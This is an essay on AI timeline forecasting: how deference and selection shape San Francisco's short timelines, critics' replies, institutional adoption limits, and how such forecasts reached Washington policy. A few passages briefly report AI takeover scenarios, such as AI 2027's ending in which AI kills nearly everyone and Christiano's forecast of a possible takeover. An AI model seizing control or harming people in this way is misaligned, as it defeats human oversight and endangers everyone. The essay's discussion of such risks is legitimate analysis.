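Some forecasters adjust their stated forecasts only slightly for other people's views, so that nobody defers to an opinion that was itself based on deference. One of them, a commenter in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay on how to plan when nobody knows the date, usually does this and gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated within five years. Including other people's views would make the commenter's forecast somewhat later and less certain. Limiting the adjustment is good practice, but it means that the timeline a forecaster quotes may be shorter than the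 one they would act on.

Deference can make timelines longer as well as shorter. When Cotra's median was still around 2050, Kokotajlo polled his readers, and their own impressions pointed to notably earlier dates than the forecasts they gave after considering other people's views. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) argues that before ChatGPT, people around Open Philanthropy and in Oxford settled on long timelines partly because shorter ones would have earned them contemptuous looks.

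Several people disputed this history. One reply to Yudkowsky described a 2017 exercise in which staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their AGI forecasts without seeing one another's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. These colleagues had probably discussed AGI before, so their forecasts weren't independent, but nobody could adjust an answer to match the others.

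If Yudkowsky is even partly right, people who had short timelines before ChatGPT deserve more credit for independence than those who adopted them afterward, because the early forecasters were disagreeing with friends who expected later dates.

### Agreement through moving and hiring

All of these problems involve people influencing one another, but selection can produce just as much agreement among people who have never met. Suppose the world has 10,000 AI researchers and 10% of them have short timelines. Of those 1,000, 30% move to San Francisco to work on AI, compared with only 3% of the other 9,000.

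| | Short timelines | Longer timelines | Share with short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone moves | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| People who move | 300 | 270 | 53% |
| People who stay away | 700 | 8,730 | 7% |

If 10% of AI researchers expect AGI soon, and those researchers are more likely than others to move to San Francisco, short timelines could become the majority view there and rare elsewhere without anyone changing their mind. Finding that 53% of the city's AI researchers expected AGI soon would then show who moves there, but would add no evidence about AGI beyond the original 10%.

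These percentages are invented, and believers may not be ten times as likely to move. But selection can happen in several steps, because believers may be more likely to apply to a lab, to get an offer and to stay. If each step favors them by slightly more than two to one, the combined effect is about ten to one. Other gatherings select people too, which is one reason critics objected to the guest list behind the safety leaders' median of 2033.

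### Why the group may still be right

Insiders could still be right, because a single piece of shared evidence can be very strong. If a result is 100 times as likely when AGI is close as when it isn't, it raises someone's probability that AGI is close from 20% to 96%, even if all 300 of their colleagues rely on the same result. Several people who examine a result are also less likely to misread it than one person is, so their agreement can show that they have understood it, though it doesn't make the result itself stronger evidence.

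Selection can also favor good judgment. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 researchers have studied the evidence carefully, and that half of them have short timelines, compared with about 6% of the rest. If people move at the same rates as before, careful researchers make up 29% of those who go to San Francisco but only 10% of the profession. The views of researchers in the city would then deserve more weight than their number alone would justify.

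But a visitor who spoke only to the careful researchers there would still get the wrong impression. About 91% of them would have short timelines, even though careful researchers as a whole would be evenly split, because most of the careful skeptics stayed away. So even if a city attracts the best judges, the views of those who live there aren't reliable evidence of what the best judges think overall.

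Before GPT-4, believers in short timelines usually made better forecasts, but they had no clear edge in 2025. Their record therefore only partly supports the idea that they read the evidence better.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The table shows what three kinds of data would look like if selection, social influence or inside information were the main reason for San Francisco's short timelines.

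| Data | Selection | Social influence | Inside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before a move and a year later, compared with those of people who stayed | Movers' timelines were already shorter before they left | Movers' timelines shorten more, wherever they work | Movers' timelines shorten more, but mainly at labs |
| Forecasts of winners and losers in a visa lottery | No difference | Winners have shorter timelines | Winners have shorter timelines if they join a lab |
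| The sources people say changed their minds | Mostly things they read before moving | The same few friends and writers | Unpublished results at their employer |

The visa lottery would be the closest to a true experiment. The United States chooses among many applicants for skilled-work visas partly by lottery, so luck largely determines which researchers who want to move there can. If those who could move and those who couldn't later differed, their beliefs when they applied would be unlikely to explain it.

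A cheaper study would test how people defer. One reader who replied to Clarke suggested asking people for a probability, showing them someone else's, and asking again. Under one simple model, people who had no earlier evidence should multiply their own odds by the other person's. For example, someone at odds of 1 to 2 who sees another person's odds of 4 to 1 should move to 2 to 1. Researchers could then add a second person who had only talked to the first, and see whether anyone changed their odds again.

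## The charge of Silicon Valley parochialism and the replies

Many critics of short timelines start by asking why programmers and investors around San Francisco expect AI to change everything within a few years. Some answer that these people want money. Others think they assume everyone's job is like their own, or have adopted an old hope of salvation through technology. Any of these explanations could be true even if AGI arrives in 2029.

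### Motives and testimony

Where a belief comes from doesn't make it false. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and the structure was correct. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of its source the genetic fallacy.

But a listener who can't check a claim has to decide how far to trust the speaker, so the speaker's motives matter. The software engineer Duncan (2026) titles one section of *Who Owns the Machines?* "A reference check is not an ad hominem". An employer who can't yet see an applicant's work is sensible to call the applicant's last boss.

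Suppose a listener gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and then hears someone say it is coming. Her new estimate should depend on how likely that person was to say so in either case. (The percentages are invented.)

| Speaker | Chance of saying so if AGI is near | Chance of saying so if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Executive who tends to exaggerate | 90% | 60% | 27% |
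| Someone who always says it | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Critics often get the last row wrong. A speaker who would say the same thing whether or not it was true gives the listener no information, so the listener should stay at 20% rather than drop to 5%.

Motives also stop mattering once people can check the claim for themselves. Williams notes that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, and that outsiders verified it. Anthropic had gone public that same week and had a strong motive to exaggerate, but the proof is still correct.

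Believers in short timelines also question their critics' motives. Shumer (2026), who runs an AI startup, wrote in *Something big is happening in AI* that anyone who still thinks AI is hitting a wall either hasn't used the current models, is judging by those of 2024, or "has an incentive to downplay what's happening". In October, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accused Pinker, a psychologist, of making personal attacks. Pinker had denied this and said he had mainly offered reasonable arguments. Readers can judge Pinker's arguments without deciding which man behaved worse.

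### Money and deference

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make the best-known case that AGI serves the interests of the people who promise it. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the term is so vague that companies can raise billions on a promise nobody can hold them to. They think the definitions mostly suit whoever offers them. For example, in a leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender also think the promise gives powerful people an excuse to neglect present problems, as when Eric Schmidt suggested that AGI would take care of climate change.

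Warnings can serve the same interests. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes tech "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Duncan similarly accuses a handful of companies of using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology.

Employees may have their own reasons to keep quiet about their doubts. According to Tangermann's *What Tech Insiders Actually Think of AI Is Extremely Revealing*, the entrepreneur Anil Dash reported in 2025 that most technical workers in the industry find AI useful but absurdly overhyped, and worry that saying so would hurt their careers. This is one man's impression of the whole tech industry, and a worker who dislikes the hype can still expect AGI by 2032. But his account is consistent with the surveys in which ordinary AI industry staff gave more cautious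 forecasts than the heads of the biggest labs.

The best reply is that many people with short timelines don't profit from them. Williams points to pioneers of the field and to forecasters with impressive records. Some have even paid for their views. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. (OpenAI later said that former employees could keep their shares.)

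Insiders with shares are becoming harder to distinguish from disinterested outsiders, however. The philosopher William MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* that Anthropic's public offering will bring "a huge unlock of charitable money" (quoted in nescio13, 2026, *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*). MacAskill helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations and has long funded research on AI risk. If much of the new money also funds that research, some of the nonprofits that assess the labs will depend financially on how well one of those labs does.

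Listeners have good reason to ask a chief executive to define AGI before giving a date for it, and to discount the date. They have much less reason to discount Kokotajlo's. Financial interest also can't explain why other people in the industry who hold similar shares expect AGI much later.

### An older faith

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the pursuit of AGI to seven movements they call by the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings with technology; effective altruism; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker groups superintelligence with space colonies and the defeat of death as promises of salvation that he thinks have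 little science behind them.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made an early version of this criticism in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk in Zagreb. He recalled that physicists had checked whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions well, but nobody has comparable laws for runaway AI. Cegłowski also defended judging an idea by the people who hold it. If people in robes and beads argue for flying saucers, their appearance is a reason to doubt them even if you can't refute their argument.

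The argument is strongest when believers held their view before they had the evidence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was forecasting human-level AI by 2029 in the late 1990s, when no computer could hold a conversation. If a movement would have said that AGI was near in any decade, its saying so in this one is not evidence that AGI is near, and the movement belongs in the last row of the table.

But many believers came from elsewhere. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing, described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, decades before effective altruism existed. Geoffrey Hinton spent most of his career on neural networks without expecting them to match people soon. In 2023, when he was in his seventies, he said he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but had changed his mind after seeing what the models could do. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who do belong to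 the circles that Gebru and Torres describe, moved their predicted dates later after progress in 2025 was slower than they had expected.

The history is more useful for explaining why the early believers found one another and why so many of them picture either paradise or extinction, with little in between. It also supports the moral criticism that a small group with unusual values is choosing a future for everyone else. That criticism would be just as serious if AGI were 50 years away, so it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

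### Generalizing from software

Shumer's essay, which went viral in February 2026, is a clear example of the inference critics have in mind. He described telling an AI what app he wanted, leaving for four hours and coming back to find the app finished and tested. "We're telling you what already occurred in our own jobs," he wrote, and warned lawyers, accountants and doctors that they were next. He concluded that no job done at a computer was "safe in the medium term."

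Sean Welsh, a technology consultant in Brisbane, accepts Shumer's observations but disputes his conclusions. In *Keep Calm and Adapt* (Quillette, 2026), Welsh argues that AI disrupted software first because programs are text and a computer can test them immediately, while medicine and law involve bodies, courts and people who must answer for mistakes.

Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), explains more exactly that AI can practice a task well if it can restart the task, make a great many attempts, and have each one scored automatically. An AI can rewrite a program thousands of times overnight, but a divorce lawyer's AI can't rerun the same divorce and may have to wait a year to learn whether its advice was good.

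Welsh adds that coding was often not the hard part of building software either. In 2010, the health service in Queensland, Australia, introduced a payroll system for about 80,000 hospital workers. It had a budget of AU$6 million but eventually cost more than AU$1.2 billion. Programmers had encoded the rules for overtime, night shifts and local exceptions before anyone properly understood them.

How far coding skill carries over to other work is partly an empirical question. Toner asked in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* where else computers can grade hard problems automatically, and how much training on those problems helps with everything else. The breakthroughs in mathematics since then don't settle the second question, because computers can check proofs, and critics like Welsh should therefore have expected AI to advance in mathematics soon after software. Success on OpenAI's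 test of work from 44 occupations is stronger evidence against these critics, though each task is still well defined and ends in a finished product that can be judged.

Results on messier work favor the critics so far. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that when AI agents tried to carry out open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. It describes "a growing chasm" between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that aren't.

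Believers in short timelines have a better argument than Shumer's. If AI can automate AI research, coding skill doesn't need to transfer directly to law or medicine, because the automated researchers could work out how to build a system that learns law. A forecaster at Redwood Research who separates easily checked software from other work still raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to almost 30%.

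Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts this route. He observes that the industry used to pursue general intelligence and now mostly pursues coding and AI research. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. A lab could automate the production of higher scores without coming much closer to a system that can run a hospital.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, raised a related objection. Labs were paying suppliers to build practice environments where models learn to use Excel or a web browser. He argued that this money is wasted if models will soon be able to learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. The labs can answer that a model that is good at Excel earns money today, which can pay for research into one that learns for itself. Patel has since shortened his own timeline.

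The criticism therefore defeats Shumer's inference from his own work to everyone else's. It is much weaker against the argument from automated research, because that argument begins with the tasks that critics agree AI does best.

### Beijing, Brussels and Stockholm

People outside the United States often find San Francisco's interest in dates for AGI peculiar. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told the New York Times in 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, sets a target for AI devices and agents to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but gives no date for AGI.

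A government's priorities don't necessarily reflect its forecasts, though. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, so its government would have good reason to emphasize applications even if every official expected AGI in 2029. Some of the country's leading developers talk about AGI much as people in San Francisco do. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal and might take two, five or ten years. Mensch also has a commercial interest, since his company can't match the American labs' spending and benefits if customers care about something other than AGI.

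Foreign agreement with San Francisco's short timelines can also be uninformative. In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the next year. Officials had once assumed this would happen in 2050. When asked for evidence, the Commission partly cited statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, so her forecast was not independent confirmation of their views.

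Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, calls it "completely baseless" to claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. Believers expect AI to build something smarter than us, she says, but nobody can specify the operations this would require, and anyone who could would already have done it. Her colleague Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that her argument proves too much, because it would rule out forecasting any technology that nobody yet knows how to build.

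Häggström has the stronger argument. Engineers can't specify the operations by which today's models write programs either, because the models learn them in training. But he has shown only that forecasts for 2030 are possible, and Hattiangadi could still be right that the evidence for them is thin. The two work at the same institute, yet they disagree as sharply as people in California and Princeton do with each other.

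### How long institutions take

One critique concerns how fast the world can change more than the people who believe in short timelines. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They separate the invention of new methods from the development of products and from their adoption by people and organizations. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the transformation of the economy to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which slowly changed nearly everything.

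The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) notes that universities, hospitals and governments make up a large share of the economy, and he expects them to use AI late and badly. He recalls telling "an AI guy" that sitting in on a Faculty Senate meeting would convince him that take-off will be relatively slow. Cowen also expects the slowest step in any process to matter more as AI speeds up the others.

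If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve, an AI that makes discovery ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4. No amount of intelligence applied to discovery could bring it below eight without changes to the trials. Cowen told *The Economist* that as AI gets stronger, "the weaknesses of the other factors" hold people back more, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025).

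Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He still gave about the same figure in a keynote posted in June 2026 in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), despite the progress since his earlier guess. He says that much extra growth will make the world very different in a few decades. The difference in output alone would be modest, since an economy that grows at 2.5% for 30 years ends up about 16% larger than one that grows at 2%.

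Kokotajlo's group replied in AI Futures' *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that critics look at the most cautious users when the boldest ones set the pace. To explain why medicine adopts AI slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. More importantly, the scenario in *AI 2027* depends on only a few early users: the government, the military and the labs, which need no regulator's permission to use their own models for research.

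Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that fast uptake does not necessarily mean large effects. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. People away from the industry can still easily miss it. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) had just taken a few weeks off for his wedding in New England when he called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Vinsel (2026) told a conference in Wisconsin that people were adopting it "in the most normal way imaginable".

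Software companies offer a good test, because they face little regulation and AI is very good at their work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all. These were the effects of coding agents:

| Outcome | Effect of adopting AI agents |
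|---|---|
| Lines of code added | Up 30% |
| Code submitted for review | Up 23% |
| Finished software tasks and projects | No significant change; a rise of more than 12% ruled out |
| Total employment | No significant change; a fall of more than 2.9% ruled out |

The extra code piled up at review. Colleagues took longer to check it, wrote more comments and sent more of it back. The study measures the average effect across firms that bought these tools, including staff who rarely used them. It also ends before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so the effects may be larger now.

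Jack Dorsey attributed Block's layoffs to AI, but *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) says the company had tripled in size during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May, one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies may not want to admit this on an official form, and the forms don't record slower hiring, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say is the main way AI affects employment.

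Similarly, at Anthropic, the amount of code per engineer grew far more than the pace of model improvement. Believers in short timelines can answer that even a doubled pace is extraordinary, particularly if it keeps rising.

Narayanan told a conference in Seoul, "We're not AI skeptics," and *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) says his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. He doesn't expect such a discontinuity soon. Commenting in September on Anthropic's data about automated research, he predicted that AI would take over every task people can specify, but that people would still be needed for the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He also worries that researchers who all consult similar models will have similar ideas, so that each gets more done while the field advances no faster.

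None of this rules out AGI by 2029. Cowen writes that his views involve no pessimism about what AI models can do, and that he bases his opinion of the technology on what people in the field tell him. He trusts insiders about AI but sensibly distrusts them about the economy, which is outside their expertise.

### Direction, speed and scale

In November 2026, Dan Williams divided the view he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterward. Each claim includes a direction of change as well as a speed and scale. In the first, for example, the direction is that AI will do more and more of the research, and the speed and scale are that it will do nearly all of it within a few years.

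Williams favors "responsible AI scepticism", his term for accepting the direction of AI progress but doubting its speed and scale. This means giving up three older arguments: that language models are "stochastic parrots", that AI can't do things it already does, and that deep learning is about to hit a wall. Bender, Gebru and two colleagues coined "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that string words together without understanding them. The table applies Williams's distinction to the main skeptical claims.

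| Skeptical claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models can't do difficult, original reasoning | Refuted by new proofs of famous open problems |
| Progress in deep learning is about to stop | Refuted for 2025 and 2026 |
| Larger training runs alone won't lead to AGI | Still open; better algorithms supplied most of the recent gains |
| Skill at checkable tasks won't carry over fully to open-ended work | Standing, though the models keep improving |
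| Institutions will take decades to absorb AI | Consistent with the evidence so far, which covers only a few years |
| Superintelligence won't arrive by 2030 | Not yet due |

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin 2026), a panel for Stanford's hundred-year study of AI concluded in November that scaling was reaching its limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The panel could be right about scaling even if AI is improving faster than ever, because labs have found other ways to improve it. Most of the surveyed AI researchers who doubted in 2025 that scaling would produce AGI haven't been proved wrong either.

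The argument that institutions will slow AI's effects doesn't depend on AI progress stopping. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in the summer of 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned that anyone persuaded by that disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. For the same reason, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does little to refute the argument, since mathematicians could check it without anyone's approval and no institution, such as a hospital, had to adopt it.

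Williams's first reason for doubt is the general rule that dramatic changes are rare and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This is a sound starting point, but people have gone wrong about AI by following it before. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad were probably using much the same rule. The rule also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so two careful people can apply it and reach estimates of 5% and 40%.

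He concedes that none of the skeptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that societies should therefore plan for the possibility that the believers are right. He also thinks that if they are right about the direction of change, it would matter enormously even if they were wrong about its speed. If the changes they expect by 2030 took until 2045, a child born this year would finish school while they were under way.

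## How San Francisco timelines reached Washington

Governments had to respond to short timelines while believers and critics were still arguing about them. The forecasts reached Washington through essays, company briefings, think tanks and people who changed jobs. It is easy to show that an official read an essay or met someone from a lab, but much harder to show that this changed the official's mind, because Washington had its own reasons for wanting powerful AI, above all its rivalry with China.

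| Who | When | On timing | On China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | No date | The US should race to AGI |
| Ben Buchanan, former White House adviser to Joe Biden | March 2025 | Something like AGI, quite likely by January 2029 | Stay ahead, but talk about safety |
| JD Vance, vice president | May 2025 | Fairly slow economic change | China might not pause if the US did |
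| David Sacks, White House adviser to Donald Trump | August 2025 | Predictions of a rapid take-off were wrong | Competition among US labs helps America win |
| Donald Trump, president | September to October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" is the government's name for AI | Rejected calls to work together on AI safety |

Only Buchanan gave a date close to San Francisco's, and he had already left the government.

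### Readers of the essays

Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* on X in September 2024, within months of its publication, and repeated its forecast of AGI by 2027. She is Donald Trump's daughter but held no office, and her recommendation was not government policy.

Vance is a better case because he was in office and described his own reading. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for a podcast that had recently featured Daniel Kokotajlo. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said in Interesting Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), referring to *AI 2027*.

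Vance did not adopt its timeline. He compared AI to the cash machine, which people in the 1970s expected to put bank tellers out of work, and said there are more tellers today than when the machines arrived. He thought AI would let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. He agreed with Douthat that this implied a relatively slow pace of change. He worried more about teenagers who prefer chatbots to dating, and about waking up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity.

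Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI. In the worse of *AI 2027*'s two endings, American leaders keep racing for much the same reason, and AI kills nearly everyone. Vance took the pressure to compete with China seriously, but he didn't draw the scenario's lesson that continuing to race could be disastrous. Still, he treated a pause as a real question, which he would have had no reason to do if he thought the scenario was silly.

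Vance could accept San Francisco's date for AGI and still see no emergency. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about catastrophe now combine very short timelines to AGI with very long timelines to AI changing the physical world. One post she links to is by Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, and she gives its timeline as "negative two months", meaning that AGI had already arrived. Vance gave no date for AGI, so he may or may not hold this combination of views.

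### What the labs told officials

Buchanan said in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that the labs rarely lobbied him for particular policies in these conversations. He said they told him that powerful AI was "coming much sooner than you think" and that the government should get ready.

Electricity was the closest thing to a request in the labs' message. In its last week, the Biden administration issued an order to speed up construction of data centers and their power supply. This is one of the clearest cases of the labs' message turning into policy, but it doesn't show that anyone in the White House accepted a date for AGI, because a company that expects to sell ordinary software worldwide also needs electricity.

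The briefings continued under Trump. Axios reported in January 2025 that Sam Altman had scheduled a closed-door session for officials in Washington at the end of the month. That spring, Anthropic advised the government in writing to expect "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. In June, Jack Clark told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that he expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026.

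Congress took up the term "AGI" more readily than San Francisco's predictions of when it will arrive. The defense bill it passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, with AGI among its subjects. Such a committee makes sense to someone who expects AGI in 2028, but also to someone who gives it a 5% chance by 2040 and wants the military to be ready.

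### Go-betweens and fellowships

Eric Schmidt has long carried ideas between California and Washington. He chaired a national commission on AI that Congress created in 2018, and when it closed in 2021 he founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work. He described the San Francisco consensus in April 2025 at an event the think tank co-hosted, so people in Washington heard about the belief from someone who only partly shared it.

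A month earlier, Schmidt had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the San Francisco company Scale AI. They compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and expected rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to giving one state dominance. Although they took superintelligence seriously, they argued against racing to build it through a Manhattan Project for AGI, because China would see the project coming and respond.

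Funding was another channel. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that the network drew lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. Horizon replied that it was independent of its funder and did not tell fellows what to think.

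The funding and the placements are facts, but they don't show what the fellows believed about timelines or whether their bosses listened. To find out, someone would have to compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Congressional offices have few staff who understand AI, so they might have welcomed a free expert whatever timeline that expert believed in.

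The evidence is stronger for RAND, a large research organization that advises the government. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models. Buchanan rejected the charge that the labs had written their own rules, telling Klein that they had not known the requirement was coming and that some disliked it. Both accounts can be true, because people worried about AI risk can shape a rule that AI companies don't want, even if the two groups mix socially.

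### People who changed jobs

Some believers in short timelines joined the government. Paul Christiano, the Berkeley researcher whose Olympiad forecast was close to the experts', became head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

Officials have also moved from government to AI labs, which makes their testimony harder to assess. Klein told listeners that Buchanan was worth hearing partly because no lab was paying him. That was true in March 2025, but Buchanan later worked for a lab, and so did Ball. A later job can't have caused an earlier belief, but the hope of getting one might have. These moves also make it harder to find witnesses who know the subject well and have no connection to the industry.

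Buchanan told Klein that people at "the right San Francisco house party" talked about their techniques, though they didn't share the models. He raised this as a security problem, since a foreign spy could go to the same party.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders first.

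The commission set no date. Its urgency suggests a fairly short timeline, because few people would reorganize industrial supplies for a technology they expected in 2070. But a commissioner who gave AGI only a small chance of arriving by 2030 might still want to keep China from getting it first.

The commission's definition of AGI left the goal of a national project very unclear. It described systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet the first condition but not the second.

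All 12 commissioners voted for the report after six hearings with 59 expert witnesses, but their vote also covered hundreds of pages about trade, Taiwan, biotechnology and unsafe consumer goods. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times in almost 800 pages, always in connection with the recommendation to build it. It also referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as a model.

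One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the published report gave no evidence of such a race. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 set targets for the size of its industry, which is a different goal from building AGI. The commission received classified briefings, so it may have known more than it could publish. Readers in Congress without access to those briefings had little evidence beyond the commissioners' word.

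The report came out five months after *Situational Awareness*, in which Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start an AGI project and compared it to the Manhattan Project. The close resemblance does not prove that the commissioners took the idea from him. Helberg had his own connections to the technology industry. He advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir and had helped found the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology executives and lawmakers together.

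By February 2026 Helberg was an under secretary of state, a more powerful position than commissioner, and he joined the American delegation to an AI summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The delegation promoted exports of American AI and rejected global governance.

### The Buchanan interview

Klein opened the March 2025 episode by saying that person after person from the labs and the government had been telling him AGI was about to arrive. He said they used to expect it in five to 15 years and now expected it in two or three. He found this persuasive partly because they had come to him "independent of each other".

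Lab researchers and former officials contacted Klein separately, but their evidence may not have been independent. By Buchanan's account, the labs had been telling the White House that AI was coming sooner than officials thought, so a researcher and a former official may both have given Klein the same lab's opinion.

Buchanan's claims were more cautious than the episode's title. He said he didn't love the term AGI, which he defined as a system capable of almost any cognitive task a human can do. He wasn't sure such a system would "quite" arrive in the next four years, but he expected something like it. When Klein asked about systems that could replace people in demanding jobs, Buchanan added "or key parts" of those jobs.

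Buchanan based this belief on trend lines that he said had looked very clear from the White House, where he had no corporate interest in hype. He did not cite secret intelligence. Aschenbrenner had praised the believers for trusting trend lines too. Buchanan's experience is therefore good evidence that a well-placed official without shares in a lab could find the public case convincing, but it adds little to that case.

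In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came but thought Klein was too certain that it was imminent. He was responding mostly to Klein, who had gone further than his guest, Buchanan. A listener who remembered only the episode's title would have remembered a prediction that neither the government nor Buchanan had quite made.

### Where the race with China came from

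People in San Francisco who expect AGI soon disagree about whether to speed up or slow down, but Klein observed that almost everyone in Washington agreed that the United States had to reach AGI before China.

Short timelines did not create that priority. In 2021, Schmidt's commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI. The Biden administration imposed its first major controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Officials were already looking for ways to stay ahead, so a forecast that made the lead seem more valuable supported what they were doing.

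Some of the essays also described AI development as a race. Aschenbrenner devoted much of *Situational Awareness* to China, and a reader in a defense ministry could act on that part without understanding scaling laws. Other parts had less influence. The commission listed two specific actions for its AGI program, the contracts and the priority rating, and neither concerned keeping AGI under human control.

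Buchanan's version kept more of the original worry. He wanted to use export controls to gain a lead, then use that lead to work on safety and coordination, possibly with China. He had flown to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. Klein called it antagonistic to cut off China's supply of chips for such an important technology, and asked whether this had made China a more intense competitor. Buchanan answered that refusing to sell someone your best technology was not a declaration of war.

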